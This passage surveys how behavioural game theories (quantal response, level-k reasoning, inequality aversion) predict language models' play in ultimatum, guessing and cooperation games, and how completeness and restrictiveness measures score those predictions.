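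In a quantal response equilibrium, proposers allow for responders' mistakes and also make mistakes themselves. If both players care only about money and λ is 0.5, the most profitable offer is $2 instead of $1, because responders turn down $1 too often. Proposers who err at the same rate offer $3.13 on average, so mistakes alone can produce an average offer of 31 per cent. About one offer in six is above half. But the average can't rise above half at any λ, because an offer of $6 always earns less than one of $4, an offer of $7 less than one of $3, and so on. This theory therefore doesn't fit Mistral or the smaller Llama either.

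### A fixed number of steps

In a level-*k* model, a level-0 player chooses without any strategy, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to the level below. In a guessing game with a target of *p* times the average, a level-*k* player who starts from 50 guesses 50*p*^*k*.

In the ultimatum game, the level-1 proposer's offer depends heavily on how level 0 is defined. If a level-0 responder tosses a coin whatever the offer, a level-1 proposer should offer nothing, which earns $5 on average. If a level-0 responder instead picks a minimum at random from $1 to $10, an offer of *x* dollars succeeds with probability *x*/10 and earns *x*(10 − *x*)/10 on average. This is highest when *x* is 5, so the level-1 proposer offers half. In both cases a level-1 responder accepts any positive offer, so a level-2 proposer offers $1.

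Level-k theory can therefore fit either a selfish or an equal offer at level 1, depending on what is assumed about the level-0 player, who may not exist. To predict offers in the ultimatum game, researchers have to choose that assumption before seeing the offers.

### Scoring a prediction

A theory that is wrong 40 per cent of the time may be poor, or it may be as good as any theory could be, if the behaviour is partly random. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure that separates these cases. It compares a theory's error with that of a naive guess and with the lowest error anyone could achieve from the same information:

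completeness = (naive error − theory's error)/(naive error − lowest achievable error)

A lookup table can estimate the lowest achievable error by predicting the typical response to each question from other people's responses to it. In one data set, 179 students in Zurich put a value on 50 lotteries. Predicting the average payout gave a squared error of 103.81, and the lookup table reduced it to 65.58. Prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and may treat losses differently from gains, reduced it to 67.38. That error is still large, but the reduction is 95 per cent of what the lookup table achieved.

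They also scored a theory, related to the level-k model, that assumes a population of players who reason to different depths. They tested it on people's first moves in unfamiliar games with three options, where a random guess is wrong two times in three. In one set of games, the theory was wrong 49 per cent of the time and the lookup table was wrong 41 per cent of the time, so the theory was 68 per cent complete. In games where the level-1 move was clearly better against random play, it was 97 per cent complete. The score depends on the games as well as the theory, so a researcher who chooses favourable games can make a theory look nearly perfect.

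### Six average offers

The table shows how well one number would have predicted every model's average offer in the ultimatum game. This is the simplest comparison, and it covers the six models in Araujo and Uhlig and the ten in Polachek and colleagues.

| Prediction for every model | Average miss, six models | Average miss, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (equilibrium) | 39.7 points | 23.7 points |
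| 50% (equal split) | 20.4 points | 26.3 points |
| 40% (usual human average) | 18.4 points | 17.3 points |

The human average is the better predictor both times, but this is weak evidence that the models are human-like. Three of the six models offered 33 per cent or less, and the other three offered 44 per cent or more. Any prediction between those figures misses by 18.4 points on average, the smallest error a single number can achieve, and the human average happens to fall in that range. Without GPT-5 mini and Gemma, the two that offered least, an equal split would predict better, with an average error of 13.3 points against 15.3 for the human average.

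All three predictions miss widely because the models differ so much from one another. On the completeness measure, with an equal split as the naive guess, the human average scores 100 per cent if the forecaster doesn't know which model is playing, because no prediction can then have an error below 18.4. It scores only about 10 per cent if the forecaster does know, because a lookup table of the six averages then has no error.

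Six averages also can't show how a model behaves in a particular game. The larger Llama, for example, made very different offers for itself and for its clients. The six models, most of which run on a notebook computer, are not a sample of the agents that firms use, so the ranking of the three predictions may not hold for those agents.

Araujo and Uhlig's regressions predict some models far better because they use the stake and the types of player. The next table gives the typical size of the error, calculated from the standard errors Araujo and Uhlig report. The first column of figures shows the error for a forecaster who knows only the model's average.

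| Model | Knowing the average | Adding stake and players | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 19 points | 5 points | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 points | 8 points | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 points | 9 points | 84% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12 points | 10 points | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 points | 17 points | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 21 points | 20 points | 14% |

The regressions explain most of the variation for four of the six. The low figure for GPT-5 mini is misleading, though, because its offers hardly vary. The regression predicts them to within about 10 points, which is more accurate than its predictions for the larger Llama. Fudenberg and colleagues also warn against judging a theory by the share of variation it explains, because that share doesn't show how much any theory could have explained. Much of the unexplained variation for GPT-5 mini and Mistral may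 be randomness that no theory using these facts could predict.

### The textbook solution without the human correction

A bolder approach is to explain why models and people differ. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo proposes that a person's choice in a game is the textbook solution plus a correction, δ, and that a language model's choice is the textbook solution alone:

*y*(human) = *y*(textbook) + δ

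*y*(model) = *y*(textbook)

The idea is that people can't do the full calculation, so they fall back on habits, reference points and comparisons with others. The solution to any famous game appears many times in a language model's training text, so the model can retrieve it without calculating. If a game isn't in that text, Teo expects the model to depart from the solution too, but in a different pattern from people.

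An older experiment gives the idea some support. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate* (2024) found that GPT-4 played the classic ultimatum game rationally but did not fully carry its strategy over to a version with an added turn. In that version, the second player made the final offer and the first could only accept or refuse it. Only the last two turns matter to a rational player, and they form an ordinary ultimatum game with the roles reversed. GPT-4's written reasoning sometimes referred to the ultimatum game by name, as we would expect if it was retrieving an answer.

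The proposal does badly on the six models, however. The ultimatum game is among the most famous in economics, and Araujo and Uhlig's prompts didn't invite fairness. On Teo's account, the models should have offered close to nothing. They offered 39.7 per cent on average, so their departure from the textbook was about as large as the human one, and three of them departed further than people do. Nor were these departures random noise. One of Teo's four tests of a genuine correction is whether it varies systematically with features such as the stake and the opponent, and for four of the models it plainly did. (The other tests look for skewed errors, for effects of earlier rounds, and for answers that stay the same when the question is reworded.)

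Evidence in Teo's own review also supports this. It cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for people. The textbook prediction is zero, so GPT-3.5 was further from it than people were. Teo describes models as "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people, but only Nash convergence fits his formula.

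One possible reply is his view that models fail to approximate the textbook solution because they lack capability, which better models could overcome. That explanation may be right for Mistral 7B, but it doesn't fit the larger Llama, which recommended small offers to its clients and gave nearly everything away when it played for itself. His other possible reply is that where the Nash equilibrium is implausible, the textbook solution can be a level-k or quantal response prediction. With so many benchmarks to choose from, almost any offer could count as a correction of zero.

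Offers above half are hard to explain with any theory so far, and the most likely explanation is what proposers believe or aim for. Araujo and Uhlig's later abstract attributes these offers to the risk of refusal. But Mistral's advice to offer $9 out of $10 maximises expected payoff only if an equal split is less than a fifth as likely to be accepted, since an equal split gives the proposer five times as much. Hardly anyone who knew the human results could believe that. A proposer trying to maximise its chance of getting something would offer $9 without any such belief. That rule has no adjustable parameters and would be easy to test by telling the proposer how likely each offer is to be accepted.

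### Theories fitted to language models

Several researchers have fitted behavioural theories to how language models play games, mostly games other than the ultimatum game. Teo tested the level-k account on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the two-thirds guessing game, larger models mostly guessed lower, as if they took more steps of reasoning, with two exceptions. The largest model guessed 44.44 almost every time. That is less than one step if the model started from 50 but exactly two if it started from 100, so the number of steps depends on which starting point the modeller assumes.

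The other exception was the model with 3 billion parameters. Developers often compress models by storing their numbers less precisely. With 4-bit numbers this model guessed about 0.91, which is roughly ten steps from 50, and with 8-bit numbers it guessed 44.51. Teo considers the low guess an artefact of compression. The result is still awkward for anyone who wants to use a fitted level to predict an agent, because further compression can move the same model from less than one step to about ten.

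Teo also compared the full range of the models' choices in a public goods game with those of 96 people in St. Gallen. At each model size, the distance between the two distributions averaged between 0.40 and 0.52. A distance of 0.40 means that at some level of contribution, the share of players contributing that much or less differed by 40 percentage points. Copies of one model cluster around one choice, and making their answers more random only widens the cluster. A mixture of models with different settings came closer to the human spread, with a relative dispersion of 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people and 0.109 for a single setting. A forecaster can therefore predict the human average with one model but still need a mixture to predict individual choices.

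Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, combined levels of reasoning with quantal response and applied the result to 22 models in 13 games. One parameter, τ, is the average number of steps. The shares of players at each level follow a Poisson distribution:

*f*(*k*) = τ^*k* *e*^(−τ)/*k*!

The other parameter, γ, represents how the setting of the game affects precision. A level-*k* player's λ is γ times *k*, so players who reason further also make fewer mistakes. If both parameters grow without limit, play approaches the Nash equilibrium.

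OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest levels in most games, but smaller models matched or beat them in some. Telling models to reason step by step raised the level of weaker models and sometimes lowered that of stronger ones. Jia and colleagues estimated both parameters separately for each game, so they didn't test whether a model's level in one game predicts its play in another. In a symmetric game with two moves, the only data are how often the model chooses the first move, and many different pairs of parameter values can often reproduce that one number.

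Zheng, Zhou and Wang (*Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, 2025) tested for human habits instead of fitting a formula. They had six models play rock-paper-scissors with payoffs altered so that the equilibrium is to choose paper half of the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. The result of the previous round influenced the next move in 63 of 126 runs by models and for 36 of 90 people. They then had models and people play against two simple programs that anyone who spotted the pattern could exploit. People beat the first program by 6.30 points on average and the second by 24.72. The models beat the first by 14.56 but lost to the second by 15.56, with DeepSeek-R1 losing by 52.67.

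A player who followed the equilibrium mix would have tied either program on average. A perfectly rational player with correct beliefs would have done better, and the human results suggest how much better. The models' habits helped or hurt them depending on the opponent, so neither the equilibrium nor the human scores predicted how well the models did.

Different language models can also fit different theories in the same game. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, gave three small models 121 games in which two players each cooperate or defect. Players always received 10 each for mutual cooperation and 5 each for mutual defection, while the payoffs for a lone defector and a lone cooperator varied. Llama's choices resembled those of more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, and Qwen's closely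 followed the Nash equilibrium. Mistral mostly cooperated when mutual cooperation offered the highest payoff, a rule that an earlier analysis had called "optimist" and found in 20 per cent of the visitors.

### Parameters and flexibility

A defender of perfect rationality can object that these rivals predict better because they have more parameters, since a theory with enough parameters fits anything. The objection applies to Araujo and Uhlig's regressions if we treat them as a theory. The regressions use eight numbers for each AI model to describe 16 situations, or 48 numbers for the six models. They also give impossible results outside the range of the data. For example, the formula for DeepSeek's model, when it plays for itself against another AI, predicts an offer of minus 10 per cent of $100,000.

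Restrictiveness makes the objection precise. *How Flexible is that Functional Form* (2020) proposes reporting it alongside completeness, and *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains the test, in which researchers generate artificial data and see how well the theory can fit them. If a theory fits made-up behaviour as well as real behaviour, we have learned little about real behaviour from it.

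A small version of this test can be done by hand. A responder who must answer offers of $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 out of $10 has 32 possible patterns of acceptance and refusal. Selfishness allows only one, which is to accept everything. Inequality aversion allows five, because the responder must accept $5 and any offer larger than one it accepts. A theory with a separate parameter for each offer allows all 32. Inequality aversion is more flexible than selfishness, but it still rules out 27 of the 32 patterns. It also rules out offering more than half, and two of the six models contradicted it by doing so.

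*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) adds a stricter measure, on which a theory scores lower if many of its parameter values fit badly. Suppose a forecaster knows only that responders dislike inequality and spreads predictions evenly over cutoffs from 0 to 50 per cent. Once GPT-5 mini has been tested, an α of 0.002 matches its cutoff exactly, so the theory gets a full score on ordinary completeness. But most of the forecaster's predictions were far off, so the theory scores lower on the stricter measure. The stricter measure therefore suits someone who has to predict an agent's behaviour before testing it.

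The objection also applies to defenses of perfect rationality that add fairness to the payoffs or errors to the players' beliefs, because those additions are parameters too.

### New prompts, games and versions

A fairer test is to fit a theory in one game and use it to predict another. The guessing-game results from Alekseenko and colleagues allow this, because the same five models aimed for two thirds of the average in one game and half of it in another. Each model's average guess in the two-thirds game gives its number of steps, which we can use to predict its guess when the target is half. GPT-4o guessed 22.0 in the two-thirds game, which is two steps from 50. Two steps in the other game would give about 12, but GPT-4o guessed 20.4.

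| Prediction for the game with a target of half | Average miss, five models | Miss, students |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (0) | 12.8 | 27.1 |
| Average guess of students | 14.3 | |
| Same number of steps as before | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Same guess as before | 2.8 | 9.6 |

For the AI models, the level-k prediction is clearly more accurate than both the equilibrium and the human average, in a game that wasn't used to fit it. But predicting that each model will repeat its earlier guess is more accurate still. For students, the level-k prediction is much better than predicting repetition. On this small test, the students adjusted to the new target roughly as level-k theory predicts, and the models adjusted much less. The comparison uses averages from one pair of games, so it is more useful as an example of how to test these predictions than as evidence of which is most accurate.

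Changes in wording cause more trouble. Polachek and colleagues found that repeating the instruction to respond as if human raised most models' offers. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) gave models personalities in the ultimatum game and interpreted the resulting patterns as effects of the prompt rather than as motives. If that is right, an estimate of α describes a model together with its prompt, and an owner who rewrites the prompt needs a new estimate.

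How researchers collect answers can matter just as much. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama to state its choice directly, its cooperation looked almost random. The human-like pattern appeared fully only after they guided the model through steps of reasoning and used Qwen to filter out illogical answers. The published fit therefore doesn't describe an agent that a firm deploys using the same model without the guidance and the filter.

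A theory fitted to one version of an AI model may fail on the next, since OpenAI's small models became less cooperative from one generation to the next while Google's Flash models became more cooperative. Retesting a new version takes only 800 queries, fifty for each of Araujo and Uhlig's 16 situations. A lookup table of the results would probably predict that version's offers in those situations better than any of the theories here.

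A theory is still needed for situations that nobody has tested, and the rivals to perfect rationality have the least evidence there. Cera Palatsi and colleagues registered predictions of how people would play games outside their original set. An equivalent test for bargaining agents would estimate α, λ or *k* from a model's ultimatum offers, publish a forecast for a game with counter-offers, and compare the forecast's error with that of the equilibrium. Nobody seems to have published such a test.
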